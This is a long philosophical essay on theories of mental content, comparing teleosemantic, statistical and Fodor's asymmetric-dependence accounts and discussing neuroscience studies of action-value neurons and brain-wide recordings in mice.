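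Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the first teleosemantic theories, starts from the system that uses a state, which she calls its *consumer*. In the frog, this is the machinery that moves the tongue. She looks at the past occasions on which the consumer's response helped the frog's ancestors survive and reproduce, and asks what the state had to correspond to for the response to help in the usual way. It had to correspond to food, since catching a small, dark, moving pellet did not help them, so the state means that there is frog food at that place and time. By the same reasoning, the bacterium's magnet represents water low in oxygen, because the magnet helps the bacterium by getting it away from oxygen, as DeLancey notes in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*.

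In Millikan's theory, the state has to correspond to food only often enough for the consumer to have benefited, not with a probability of 1. In the 1,000 encounters, dogs caused 285 of the 300 tokens of "X" and foxes caused the other 15, so the content was *dog or fox* under Dretske's definition of information. For Millikan, the content can still be *dog*, provided that responding to "X" was beneficial because of the dogs.

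Critics have argued that Millikan's procedure gives contents that are too specific. Eating an infected fly did not help any frog, and neither did catching a fly with a crow nearby. So perhaps the state means *food that is not infected, with no crow nearby*. Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing a state with that content only if the frog's eyes received information about infections and crows. It isn't clear that this reply is enough, because the frog's eyes receive information about food only in the sense that small, dark, moving things are often edible, and such things may well be healthy just as often.

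Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is a different objection to the theory. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. She argues that a state need not be caused by the properties it represents, since animals represent food even though food value is invisible.

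Neander starts instead from the system that produces the state and asks what that system has the function of responding to. Natural selection can favour a sensitivity only if some ancestor had it. A frog's visual system has never been sensitive to food value, or to whether something belongs to the order of flies. It has been sensitive to size, darkness and movement, so the frog's state means that something small, dark and moving is present. Likewise, the kimu's state means red. Neander argues that scientists also need these contents to explain how vision works, because in mainstream theories of perception an animal represents a thing's surface features before anything that lies behind them.

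A drawback of Neander's account is that it counts fewer of the frog's responses as mistakes. When the frog snaps at a pellet, it has seen the pellet correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. The frog can still be wrong, as when one with damage to the thalamus tries to catch the experimenter's hand or its own legs. But many philosophers had assumed that snapping at a pellet was the kind of error a theory should explain.

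Suppose that a state in a rabbit's brain occurs when the rabbit sees a dog and makes it run. The state might mean *dog*, or it might mean *thing that looks like a dog*. Natural selection would not have favoured the state if things that look like dogs had been harmless, or if dogs had looked like trees, so its evolutionary history does not settle which it means. Neander's theory favours the appearance, so a token caused by a fox that looks enough like a dog at dusk is true. Millikan's theory favours whatever made running worthwhile, which is danger, and since foxes also eat rabbits, the token is true on her theory too. Neither theory yields *dog*. That may be correct for a rabbit but is wrong for a person who thinks about dogs, although Neander offers her account only for sensory states, not concepts.

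Others have proposed contents between these two. Nicholas Agar suggests *small, dark, moving frog food*. Manolo Martínez suggests *fly*, because he takes the state to represent the natural kind that explains why being small, dark and moving tends to go with being nutritious. Karl Bergman accepts that the content of the frog's state is somewhat indeterminate, like the meaning of a vague word, but argues that this problem does not carry over to human beliefs and desires. I find this plausible for frogs, because little depends on which content we choose. I would be less comfortable accepting indeterminacy in a person's desires, because whether someone wants dogs or things that look like dogs determines what would satisfy them.

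### Swampman

Functions of this kind depend on history, so content does too. Donald Davidson (1987) imagined particles colliding by chance to form an exact physical duplicate of him. This "Swampman" talks like Davidson and fools his friends. But none of his parts has evolved and he has learned nothing, so on Dretske's theory, as on Millikan's and Neander's, he has no beliefs or desires. Ludwig makes a similar point with someone who has existed for exactly five minutes. We would still explain that person's actions by citing reasons, without any interest in how the person had learned to do them.

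On Dretske's theory, Swampman would lack mental content at first, but he would soon acquire some because he could begin to learn at once. What his internal states had indicated would not be a structuring cause of the connections he arrived with, so if he greeted Davidson's wife on the first morning, no belief of his could explain it.

Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition that Swampman has beliefs is false. In 1700 people could easily imagine water that was not H₂O, but there could be no such thing. If content depends on history, a Swampman with beliefs is equally impossible, however easily we imagine him. David Papineau, another early defender of teleosemantics, says instead that the theory describes what content is in the actual world, so it does not matter what an imaginary creature would have. Peter Schulte objects that this gives up the aim of saying what content consists in.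 The comparison with water is a stronger reply than Papineau's, but it assumes that content has a hidden historical nature, which the Swampman example calls into question.

*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* suggests that the intuition depends on Swampman's surroundings. Even people who grant him thoughts about the things around him become reluctant to do so if he appears in a place with no oxygen, unfamiliar kinds of things and light too chaotic to carry information. They seem to be responding to how well his brain states fit his present surroundings, which is closer to covariation than to history. If history does matter, however, a complete description of someone's brain and present surroundings is not enough to derive the content of "X", because one would also need to know how "X" came to be there.

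### Innate and new concepts

The strict requirement of 1986 is open to Fodor's earlier objection about innate states. It would deny them any definite content, though frogs can catch flies without learning to, and some psychologists think that human infants have a few innate concepts. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped the requirement as a general rule, while still holding that only learning produces content that can explain behaviour. Natural selection can give innate states their functions, but then every innate state has the same ambiguity as the bacterium's, which could represent either the magnetic field or the oxygen-poor water.

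New concepts raise the opposite problem, because they have no history of success. A child can learn about aardvarks from a book and think about them the same evening, before any such thought has brought her a reward. New desires raise the problem too. On Papineau's theory, a desire is for the effect that evolution or learning favoured it for producing. But John may want to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, and neither process has ever favoured a desire for producing that effect. Papineau could answer that the desire is built from concepts John already has, which acquired their contents in simpler beliefs and desires. This would help explain John's desire, but Papineau would still have to explain where the simpler concepts come from.

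Millikan (1995), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, defends the more general answer that evolution can give a function even to something unique to one individual. A chameleon's skin may take on a pattern no chameleon has had before, yet the pattern has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it evolved to match the skin to the background. A mechanism for forming concepts could likewise give a function to a day-old concept. What "X" means would then depend on what this mechanism evolved to match. If it evolved to find natural kinds, as Martínez's proposal about the frog would suggest, then a child who meets a few dogs could acquire a concept of dogs, and applying it to the fox at dusk would be a mistake from the start. If it evolved only to group things that look alike, the fox would belong to the group.

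## Choosing the strongest statistical link, in theory and in the laboratory

Dretske turned to learning and functions because his definition of information allowed no exceptions. Other theorists still use statistics but do not require certainty. They take the content of "X" to be whichever candidate has the strongest statistical link to "X". That link can be imperfect, so the theory allows a fox to trigger "X" by mistake without appealing to a teacher or an evolutionary past.

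### The most efficient cause

*The Best Test Theory of Extension* (Rupert 1999) proposes that a person's mental symbol "X" refers to the natural kind, such as a species or chemical substance, with the highest *success rate* for "X". A kind's success rate is the proportion of the occasions on which its members caused the person to token any mental symbol that included a tokening of "X".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an imaginary organism that has met members of three kinds on 13 occasions.

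| Kind | Encounters | Encounters that caused "X" | Success rate | Share of all "X" tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| K1 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 50% |
| K2 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 37.5% |
| K3 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 12.5% |

On Rupert's theory, "X" refers to K2, although K1 caused more tokens of "X". The success rate is P("X" | K), the probability of the symbol given the kind. The last column shows P(K | "X"), the probability of the kind given the symbol, which Dretske wanted to be 1.

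Rupert's choice deals neatly with thoughts that other thoughts cause. Perhaps only 5% of someone's "horse" tokens come from horses, and the rest from conversation and daydreams. That does not matter, because when a horse makes the person think of anything, "horse" is among the symbols about 99% of the time. In the 1,000 encounters used to test Dretske's definition, "X" fired for 95% of the dogs and 15% of the foxes. So "X" refers to dogs, and the foxes were mistakes. (This assumes that the dogs and foxes that failed to set off "X" set off some other symbol, since Rupert ignores encounters that cause no thought.)

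Electrodes cause little trouble for the theory, because only a person's actual history counts and few people have ever had an electrode in their brain. LSD is a real chemical kind that people do take, but it presumably triggers many different symbols, so its success rate in causing any one of them is low. Rupert says the same about the heart, which helps to cause every thought a person has.

Questions are a harder case for Rupert's theory. A small child may answer "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" more reliably than she recognises actual pigs, which she seldom meets. If questions form a natural kind, then on Rupert's theory her symbol for pigs refers to the question. Rupert could reply that he admits only kinds that the non-intentional sciences use, and that a question is partly defined by what it means. But the child is responding to a pattern of sound, and a science of sound might have a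 use for that kind of pattern.

Systematic mistakes are a worse problem for Rupert's theory. Suppose someone recognises 95% of mice and takes every shrew for a mouse. Shrews then have the higher success rate, 100%, so the person's symbol for mice refers to shrews, and applying it to an actual mouse is always a mistake. Rupert does suggest that the difference in success rates should be statistically significant, which it would not be if the person had met only a handful of shrews. But in that case the symbol has no reference.

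Rupert intends the rule only for symbols whose reference does not depend on the thinker's intentions. His example is an infant's symbol for *object*. An adult may intend "dog" to cover whatever zoologists count as dogs, and for such cases Rupert wants a further principle that builds on the rule. He doubts that the rule applies to species at all. So even if the rule is correct, it covers few of the concepts that adults use in their beliefs and desires.

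### Measuring the link in both directions

Narrowing K to the members that "X" detects best can raise P("X" | K), while adding something to K never lowers P(K | "X"). In the 1,000 encounters, P("X" | K) is 0.95 for *dog* and 0.75 for *dog or fox*, so choosing the content with the higher P("X" | K) gives *dog*. Choosing by P(K | "X") gives the disjunction, as Dretske's definition did.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that neither direction of the statistical link should take priority, because what an animal needs depends on the consequences of its errors. If food is scarce and attacking the wrong thing does no harm, a predator needs a state that prey nearly always set off. A female who would lose a breeding season by mating with the wrong species needs a state that almost nothing but males of her own species sets off, even if nine out of ten of those males fail to do so. Rupert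 replies that males of her own species could still have the highest success rate at setting off the state, even if that rate were only 10%. He adds that a human thought rarely leads to one fixed response, so it has no definite harm or benefit.

*Mutual information* takes account of both directions. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

> I("X"; K) = H("X") − H("X" | K)

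H("X") is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether "X" will fire. If "X" fires with probability p, then H("X") = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H("X" | K) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know whether K holds.

"X" fires in 300 of the 1,000 encounters, so the initial uncertainty about whether it fires is 0.88 bits. If we learn whether each animal is a dog, 0.29 bits remain in the 300 encounters with dogs, where "X" fires 95% of the time, and 0.15 bits remain in the other 700, where it fires 15 times. The weighted average is 0.19 bits, so the mutual information between "X" and *dog* is 0.88 − 0.19 = 0.69 bits. If we learn only whether each animal is in the category *dog or fox*, 0.81 bits remain in the 400 encounters with dogs or foxes and none in the other 600. The weighted average is then 0.32 bits and the mutual information is 0.56 bits. *Dog* has the higher mutual information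 with "X", so it is the content of "X", and the 15 tokens that foxes caused are false.

The measure also gives the right result for the mice. Suppose 1,000 encounters include 300 with mice and 20 with shrews. At the same recognition rates as before, *mouse* scores 0.67 bits and *shrew* only 0.03, because shrews account for so few of the tokens.

Mutual information cannot be the whole theory, however, because it doesn't distinguish positive from negative correlations. "X" shares the same amount of information with *not a dog* as with *dog*. In the encyclopedia's example, K2 scores 0.19 bits and K3 scores 0.18, although meeting a K3 makes "X" *less* likely. Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and neuroscientist who developed one of the first theories of this type, avoids the problem by requiring positive dependence. According to *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Eliasmith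 considers both how responses depend on stimuli, which is the observer's perspective, and how stimuli depend on responses, which is the animal's.

Marius Usher, a cognitive scientist, proposed a similar theory in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) and restated it in *Comment on Ryder’s SINBAD Neurosemantics* (2004). For Usher, a mental state represents whatever it shares the most information with, provided that thing can also cause it. To compare candidates for a single state, Usher looks at the probability of the state given each object. He does this because of cases like a nervous animal whose alarm state goes off at every rustle. Most of its alarms are false, so the probability of danger given the state is low, but danger still sets off the state more reliably than the wind does.

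This instruction brings Usher's theory close to Rupert's. One token of "X" carries log₂(P("X" | K) / P("X")) bits of information about a condition K. Since P("X") is the same for every candidate, ranking candidates by this quantity gives the same order as ranking them by success rate, with shrews above mice. The figures of 0.69 and 0.56 come from averaging over all encounters, including those that produce no token of "X".

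The averaged measure has its own weakness because it depends on how common things are. Suppose the person moves to a place where 1,000 encounters include 20 dogs and 600 foxes. "X" still fires for 95% of dogs and 15% of foxes, so the success rates are unchanged, but *dog* now scores 0.06 bits and *dog or fox* scores 0.08. On this measure, the content of "X" has changed to *dog or fox*, even though nothing in the person's brain has changed.

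Usher regards mistakes as a normal result of noise in the brain, whereas teleosemantic theories usually explain them as failures of function. He also disagrees with those theories about whether a cell's history determines what it represents. In one experiment he cites, monkeys learned to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, and then had to respond to a different aspect of the pictures. Some cells in the prefrontal cortex that had responded to cats began, in Usher's description, to respond to animals with long legs. On a historical theory, these cells would probably still represent cats. Usher holds that they now represent long-legged animals, and a neuroscientist recording from them would surely describe them the same way.

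### Which candidates may compete

So far the only candidates have been *dog*, *fox* and *dog or fox*. Suppose that the 15 foxes that set off "X" were the only foxes the person saw in poor light.

| Candidate K | P("X" given K) | P(K given "X") | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dog | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Fox | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Dog or fox | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Fox in poor light | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
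| Dog, or fox in poor light | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

None of the columns now ranks *dog* first. On the first measure "X" means *fox in poor light*, so every "X" thought caused by a dog is false. On mutual information it means *dog, or fox in poor light*, and the person has never made a mistake. This result depends on how reliably poor light misleads the person. If another 30 foxes in poor light had failed to cause "X", *dog* would have come out just ahead.

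But if we can describe conditions as finely as we like, we can find a stronger link. The condition that holds on exactly the 300 occasions when "X" fires shares all 0.88 bits with it, and no condition can share more. So unless we restrict the candidates, the strongest-link rule reduces to the crude causal theory, on which "X" means whatever causes it.

Rupert considers only natural kinds, by which he means any kinds that successful non-intentional sciences find useful. Biologists define species in several competing ways, but he is willing to admit every definition that proves useful and compare more success rates. The restriction presumably excludes *dog, or fox in poor light*. A male chimpanzee that has a single symbol for females with oestrus swelling poses a problem. To get the right reference, Rupert allows the overlap of two natural kinds to count as a kind when the sciences give a reason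 for it. He admits he is uncomfortable with this, since a critic could construct counterexamples by choosing the right overlap. *Fox in poor light* seems to be one, because foxes are a biological kind, light levels matter in biology, and the overlap has a success rate of 100%.

Rupert defends the restriction by pointing out that we explain what people do by citing their thoughts about natural kinds. For example, John goes to a dude ranch because he is thinking about horses. This is a good reason to want a theory that lets people think about horses, but it does not show that only natural kinds may compete, since people also act on thoughts about chairs and money.

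Another idea is to penalise complicated candidates. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, describe how to treat hypotheses about content as statistical models, so that the Akaike information criterion applies to them. This criterion scores a model on how well it fits the data and subtracts 2 points for each adjustable parameter. This gives a principled reason to reject a disjunction that fits only slightly better than *dog*. In the case in the table, however, *dog, or fox in poor light* fits the firing of "X" better by about 143 points, so it would win even with several extra parameters.

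Heemskerk also chooses the item with the most mutual information, a rule he calls maxMI, but he uses the system's function to restrict the candidates to those that could help to explain the capacity in question. In one of his examples, the capacity is recognising faces, and the candidates are measurements such as the distance between the eyes or the width of the mouth. He follows Cummins, for whom a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. A function in this sense doesn't have to come from evolution or learning, so Swampman's states could have functions from the start.

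The natural capacity to choose for "X" is recognising dogs, and *dog, or fox in poor light* plays no part in explaining how anyone does that. But the person also has a capacity to sort animals exactly as they do, including foxes at dusk, and the disjunction describes that capacity perfectly. Choosing the first capacity because "X" is a symbol for dogs would assume the answer. Choosing it because the person recognises dogs well and needs to do so is more promising, but it brings back the question of what a state is for, which the move from requiring certainty to requiring only the strongest link was supposed to make unnecessary.

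### Neurons that seem to track value

Heemskerk argues that parts of cognitive neuroscience already follow maxMI without stating it. Neuroscientists certainly do label neurons by their statistical links with the world, and a dispute about *action values* shows how this can go wrong. An action value is an estimate of the reward that an action will bring. In a popular model, each reward moves the estimate for the chosen action a little way towards what the animal has just received:

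> new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. Experimenters cannot observe these values directly, so they infer them from an animal's choices and rewards, then look for neurons whose firing rises or falls with the inferred values. Many studies have reported such neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain involved in learning from reward.

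Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tested the usual method for finding action-value neurons. They simulated a learner that chose repeatedly between two actions while the chances of reward changed from one block of trials to the next. The method counts a neuron as an action-value neuron if its firing correlates significantly with exactly one of the two actions' values. It identified 42% of 20,000 simulated neurons that encoded an action value. It also identified 42% of 20,000 simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and had nothing to do with the task, although only about 10% would be expected by chance.

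The drifting neurons passed because action values also change slowly. Two slowly changing quantities often rise or fall together for a while by chance, but the statistical test treats each trial as independent evidence. Longer experiments do not help, and for randomly drifting neurons they make false positives more likely. Real neurons gave similar results. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared the simulated action values with recordings from unrelated experiments, 36% of neurons in a monkey's motor cortex and 23% in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats passed as action-value neurons.

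As a remedy, they required a neuron to correlate better with the values from its own session than with those from other sessions. In one set of recordings from the basal ganglia of rats, the proportion of action-value neurons fell from 32% under the ordinary test to 3.6% under the stricter one. The stricter test also misses more genuine cases, and it detected only 29% of the simulated neurons that encoded action values.

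Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied with a new analysis of their own recordings from rats and monkeys. They argued that comparing sessions was too strict for their rat experiments, because every session had a similar pattern of blocks, so the values in different sessions were correlated. They added three tests, after checking on simulated data that none of the four produced too many false positives. On the three added tests, action-value signals exceeded chance in every rat brain area they examined except one part of the striatum. Even on the strictest test, the signals exceeded chance in several areas, including the striatum as a whole. So drift does not explain all the evidence, though it may well explain some of the earlier results.

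Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had raised a second problem, which is closer to the disjunction problem. An animal can learn to choose well without estimating the value of any action. They simulated a learner that kept a single number, W, which rose or fell after each trial and set the probability of choosing the first action. This probability is called the learner's *policy*. They then simulated neurons that encoded only the policy, and the usual method classified 38% of them as action-value neurons. The policy correlates with both of the action values inferred from the learner's behaviour, positively with one and negatively with the other. In a noisy neuron, often only one of these correlations reaches significance, and the method treats the other as absent.

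A rule that chose the strongest link would do better than one that counted significant correlations, provided the policy was among the candidates. If action values are related to a neuron's firing only through the policy, they cannot share more information with the firing than the policy does. (For the same reason, such a rule favours nearer links in a causal chain over more distant ones.) But if a researcher compares only the two action values, the rule will still choose one of them. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein point out that the alternatives are endless. A neuron might encode any weighted sum of the two values, or their ratio, and no experiment can exclude every possibility.

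Many of the real neurons in the 2021 study correlated with more than one variable. Shin and colleagues used the difference between the two action values as a stand-in for policy, and their sum for the value of the animal's whole situation. Depending on the brain area, between 26% and 63% of the action-value neurons also correlated with the sum, and between 13% and 43% with the difference. At most 23% in any area correlated with an action value alone. For many of these neurons, the strongest link would be with some weighted mixture that has no name in any theory of choice. Perhaps the vehicle of content is then a whole population of neurons rather than one cell.

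This may matter less for brain science than for a theory of content. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, had earlier found that different layers of a region in the mouse brain specialise in different decision variables. That analysis assumed each neuron encoded only one variable, but they found that the result held without this assumption. So a researcher can learn how a circuit is organised without settling what each cell represents. But someone who wants to know what a person values needs to know what the signal stands for, and experiments often leave this open. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* reports a value signal that could concern the action, the option the animal chose or something else, because the task was not designed to separate them.

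### Signals across the whole brain

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), by Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, covers almost the whole brain, whereas most studies record from a few regions that the researchers already suspect are involved. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task, turning a wheel to bring a striped patch to the centre of a screen. The mice got a sip of water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a short wait for a wrong one. The main analysis included 62,857 neurons in 201 brain regions.

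The researchers could tell from the activity of nearly every region whether the mouse had just received a reward or the noise. They could decode the speed of the wheel from 163 of the 201 regions. The signals for other variables were weaker. When the researchers held related variables constant, 4% of neurons correlated with the mouse's coming choice and only 0.5% with the side on which the patch appeared. To guard against the problem of slow drift, they checked their results against simulated sessions and against wheel movements from other sessions.

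A companion study, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, examined the mouse's expectation about where the patch would appear. At least 20% to 30% of regions encoded this expectation, from early visual areas to motor areas. Signals are less widespread in some tasks. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* reports recordings from several forebrain regions, with correlates of future choice specifically in the secondary motor cortex.

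The reward signal is the most relevant to a theory of desire and also the most ambiguous. The activity that followed a water reward often oscillated about ten times a second, in step with the mouse's licking. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that much of the signal may reflect movement rather than how good the reward is. They suggest recording while the mouse makes the same movements for water it no longer wants. Until someone does this, a researcher who looks for "reward neurons" by correlation will find them in almost every part of the brain, and many of them may be involved in licking.

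### Carrying information and being put to use

A neuron can share a great deal of information with something without the rest of the brain using that information. To find out whether a signal matters to an animal's behaviour, researchers have to interfere with it. Meshulam and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which animals behaved much as before after researchers silenced a region that seemed to take part in a decision. In *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions* (2026), Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues found that the effect of silencing parts of the cortex depended on what a mouse was doing. Silencing tended to increase bias towards one side in mice that were attending to the evidence, and to reduce it in mice that were already favouring one side. Silencing is also imprecise, because it removes everything a region does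 rather than one variable.

An artificial system allows a cleaner test because a researcher can set each variable directly. In the simulated learner that kept only the number W, changing W changes the choices, but the program never computes action values, so there are none to change. A researcher who saw only the choices, the rewards and the firing of the simulated neurons could still infer two action values from the behaviour and find neurons that seemed to encode them.

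The same caution applies to networks that learn a task. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* examined 20 artificial networks that had learned to choose between two goods. Every network had units that seemed to encode the value of an offer, the value of the chosen good, and the choice. The researchers identified these units by correlating their activity with each variable, as is done with neurons, but the variables were also correlated with one another. For instance, chosen value rose with the total value of the two offers.

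A unit in such a network could copy the value of the first good perfectly but have no outgoing connections. By any measure of correlation, it would represent that value as well as anything could, but setting it to zero or to a million would not change the network's choices. Another unit might track the difference between the two values less precisely but determine every choice. The strongest-link rule correctly identifies what the first unit carries information about, but the second unit is the one that matters for identifying the network's goal. Dretske's and Millikan's theories both take into account how a representation is used, and the first unit shows why a purely statistical theory needs something similar.

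### Whether content is only a gloss

One response is that there is no fact about what a neuron represents. The philosopher Frances Egan holds that a computational theory explains a mental capacity by describing the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. A scientist who adds that the mechanism's states represent edges or faces is offering a gloss, which connects the mathematics to the capacity that the scientist set out to explain. Different purposes could call for different glosses, so on this view it would be no surprise if two laboratories gave the same neuron different labels.

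Heemskerk accepts Egan's standard that content can explain something only if it is essential to the explanation and reasonably determinate. He concedes that much of cognitive science does not meet this standard, but argues that some of it does, and his main examples are studies of how brains recognise faces and objects. The capacity these studies examine is partly defined by something outside the brain, since recognising a face means responding to it across changes of angle and lighting. An account of the internal computation that never mentioned faces would leave out what it was meant to explain.

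This is a good answer for face recognition, but it helps less with value. Researchers agree on what a face is and can vary one measurement of it at a time. The dispute about the striatum is over which quantities the brain computes, and the simulated learner shows that a system computing different quantities can produce much the same behaviour. To apply Heemskerk's rule, a researcher must also first specify which capacity a state contributes to. After that, the mutual information is a matter of fact and does not depend on what the researcher wants. But Egan is right to the extent that a researcher who starts from a different capacity may compare different candidates and arrive at a different content.

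## Fodor's asymmetric-dependence condition

Fodor's theory does not depend on how often things happen, unlike the statistical rules, which all rely on counting. Dogs cause "X" and so do foxes in poor light, but he thought the second link existed only because of the first. If dogs did not cause "X", foxes would not either, but dogs could still cause "X" if foxes stopped doing so. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, gives the everyday example that there can be bicycles without cycling, but no cycling without bicycles.

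Fodor first published the theory in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised it in "A Theory of Content" (1990). Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, sets out the 1990 version as four conditions. Applied to dogs, they come to this. "X" means *dog* if:

1. It is a law that dogs cause "X".
2. Dogs have actually caused some tokens of "X".
3. If anything other than a dog actually causes "X", it does so only because dogs cause "X", and dogs do not cause "X" because it does. This dependence holds at a time and is not a matter of history.
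4. Things other than dogs have actually caused some tokens of "X".

The third condition is the most important. Under Dretske's definition of information, "X" could not mean *dog* if even one fox caused it. For Fodor, "X" can mean *dog* even if foxes cause most of its tokens, as long as the link between foxes and "X" depends on the link between dogs and "X", and not the reverse.

Fodor also does not need a special rule against disjunctions. Suppose it is a law that dogs cause "X" and also a law that dogs or foxes cause "X". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the disjunctive law would fail if dogs stopped causing "X", but the law about dogs could survive without the disjunctive one, since dogs might cause "X" when foxes did not. The disjunctive law therefore depends asymmetrically on the law about dogs. If "X" really meant *dog or fox*, neither animal's link to "X" would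 depend asymmetrically on the other's.

### Laws, not events

Fodor's laws are less strict than those of fundamental physics. Hilary Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, compares them to a geologist's generalisation that, other things being equal, rocks of one stratum lie below those of another. Even that is stricter than Fodor needs, because many dogs pass without making anyone think of dogs. Putnam suggests that the law amounts to the claim that dogs frequently, or perhaps only sometimes, cause "X". An apple might once make someone think of dogs too, but Fodor would deny that any law connects apples with "X".

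The theory has to be about laws because single events do not depend on one another in the way the theory requires. If a fox at dusk caused "X" last Tuesday, no particular dog had to cause it first. And if every dog died tonight, foxes at dusk would still cause "X" tomorrow, although no dog would. The law linking dogs to "X" would still hold, because it connects the *property* of being a dog with the property of causing "X", and it would still be true that a dog would cause "X" if there were one. A law also covers the dogs that a person never meets, so "X" can mean dogs in general and not just the local ones.

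In a passage that Rønning quotes, Fodor says that such connections between properties are more basic than truths about what would happen to individual things, and that one can know of a law without knowing which of those truths follow from it. He is therefore reluctant to define dependence by asking what would happen if dogs did not cause "X", though in practice he often asks this.

### Keeping a meaning whatever the cause

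A shopping list, barking on the radio or a stray memory can make someone think of dogs, and the thought is about dogs each time. Fodor called this the *robustness* of meaning. He thought that explaining it and solving the disjunction problem were the same task, since both require an account of how "X" can have many causes and one content.

Fodor thought his rivals were wrong to look for a situation in which only dogs cause "X" and then take the content of "X" to be whatever causes it there. Stampe appealed to normal conditions, Dretske to the period in which "X" is learned, and others to the conditions under which natural selection shaped the brain. But as Boghossian points out, one thought can cause another even when nothing has gone wrong, so thoughts about other things could still cause "X" in these situations. Fodor wanted a theory that accepted all the causes of "X" and picked out one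 of them by its relation to the others.

This is a good argument against those three proposals, but it doesn't show that only asymmetric dependence can succeed. Rupert's later theory also allows most tokens of a symbol to have causes outside its content.

Fodor needs the fourth condition because asymmetric dependence is common in nature and mostly has nothing to do with meaning. Lightning starts forest fires, and forest fires char trees. Lightning chars trees in this way only because fires do, and fires would still char trees if lightning never started one. But a charred tree is not a thought about fire. Fodor replies, as Rønning explains, that in such cases the effect never occurs without the middle link in the causal chain. Every tree that lightning chars by starting a fire is also charred by fire, whereas "X" can occur without a dog anywhere in its causal chain.

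Rønning doubts that this is enough to keep meaning out of the rest of nature. Fodor argues that the word "smoke" means smoke and not fire, but Rønning points out that Fodor also needs to show that smoke itself does not mean fire in the way a thought does. The third condition seems to rule smoke out, because a theatrical smoke machine would work just as well if fires gave off no smoke, so smoke has a cause that does not depend on fire. But the conditions are not restricted to symbols, and some other physical state might happen to meet them.

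Such a state would be a counterexample, because Fodor offered the conditions as sufficient for content, though not as necessary. He thought that geologists may talk about mountains as long as someone could in principle state, in naturalistic terms, what would be enough to make a physical thing a mountain, and that psychologists need the same for content. A thought about dogs that fails one of the conditions therefore doesn't refute the theory. The theory just does not determine what that thought is about. But if this were true of most human thoughts, the theory would be of little use to psychology. Adams and Aizawa (1992) argue in *“X” means X* that the conditions are both too weak and too strong.

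### Salivating to a bell

Fodor requires the dependence to hold at a time because of an objection he considered in 1987. Food makes a dog salivate. If someone rings a bell at every meal, the bell comes to make the dog salivate too, but only because food already did. Food's effect did not depend on the bell. If this counted as asymmetric dependence, the dog's salivation would mean *food*, but salivation is not a thought and cannot be mistaken about anything.

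Fodor's reply is that the bell depends on the food only historically. To test for the kind of dependence he has in mind, we have to suppose that food stopped causing salivation at some moment after the training and ask whether the bell would stop at that same moment. If training has given the bell a route of its own, it would not. (The bell might instead work by making the dog expect food. Then the two routes could share their last step, and a change to that step would stop both.)

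The same requirement deals with a stranger case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which someone comes to apply "X" to dogs only through observing foxes. The link with dogs depends historically on the link with foxes, but that should not make "X" mean *fox*.

In *Covariance II*, Cummins calls the requirement rather ad hoc. He imagines a tribe that needs a mouse for a potion, although nobody has seen a mouse for generations. A girl called Broomhilda learns to catch one by practising on shrews. She knows that only mice work in the potion, but she could not tell a mouse from a shrew. According to Cummins, her symbol means *mouse*, yet its links to mice and to shrews depend historically on each other, since she was trained only because of mice and responds to mice only because she trained on shrews. Setting history aside removes this mutual dependence, but her symbol still does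 not obviously mean *mouse*, because mice and shrews would then affect her in the same way.

### How much history counts

In 1987, Fodor more or less held that only the present matters, so a person's past has no bearing on what "X" means. In 1990 he added the second condition, which for "dog" requires actual contact with dogs, to deal with things that a person has never encountered.

Boghossian illustrates the problem with an imaginary substance, ABC, which differs from water in its chemistry but behaves differently only under gravity so strong that no human could survive it. Suppose there is plenty of ABC on Pluto and none on Earth. Anyone who came across it would think it was water. A theory that considers only laws therefore cannot exclude ABC from the content of our symbol for water. The second condition excludes ABC because it has never caused a token of that symbol. The third condition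 also became easier to satisfy, since it now covers only things that actually cause "X".

Boghossian argues that this has serious drawbacks for Fodor's theory. A simple symbol can no longer mean something that has never existed, such as a unicorn. If there were traces of ABC in our lakes, ABC would have caused some tokens, and the difficulty would return. The same difficulty arises for minerals that nobody can tell apart.

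By *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor had gone back to relying on laws alone. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, explain that he distinguishes two views in that book. On the first, "X" gets its content from the things that have caused it, while on the second it gets its content from the things that would cause it, whether or not they ever have. Fodor discusses Swampman, the accidental duplicate with no past, and accepts the second view, on which Swampman has thoughts from the moment he appears.

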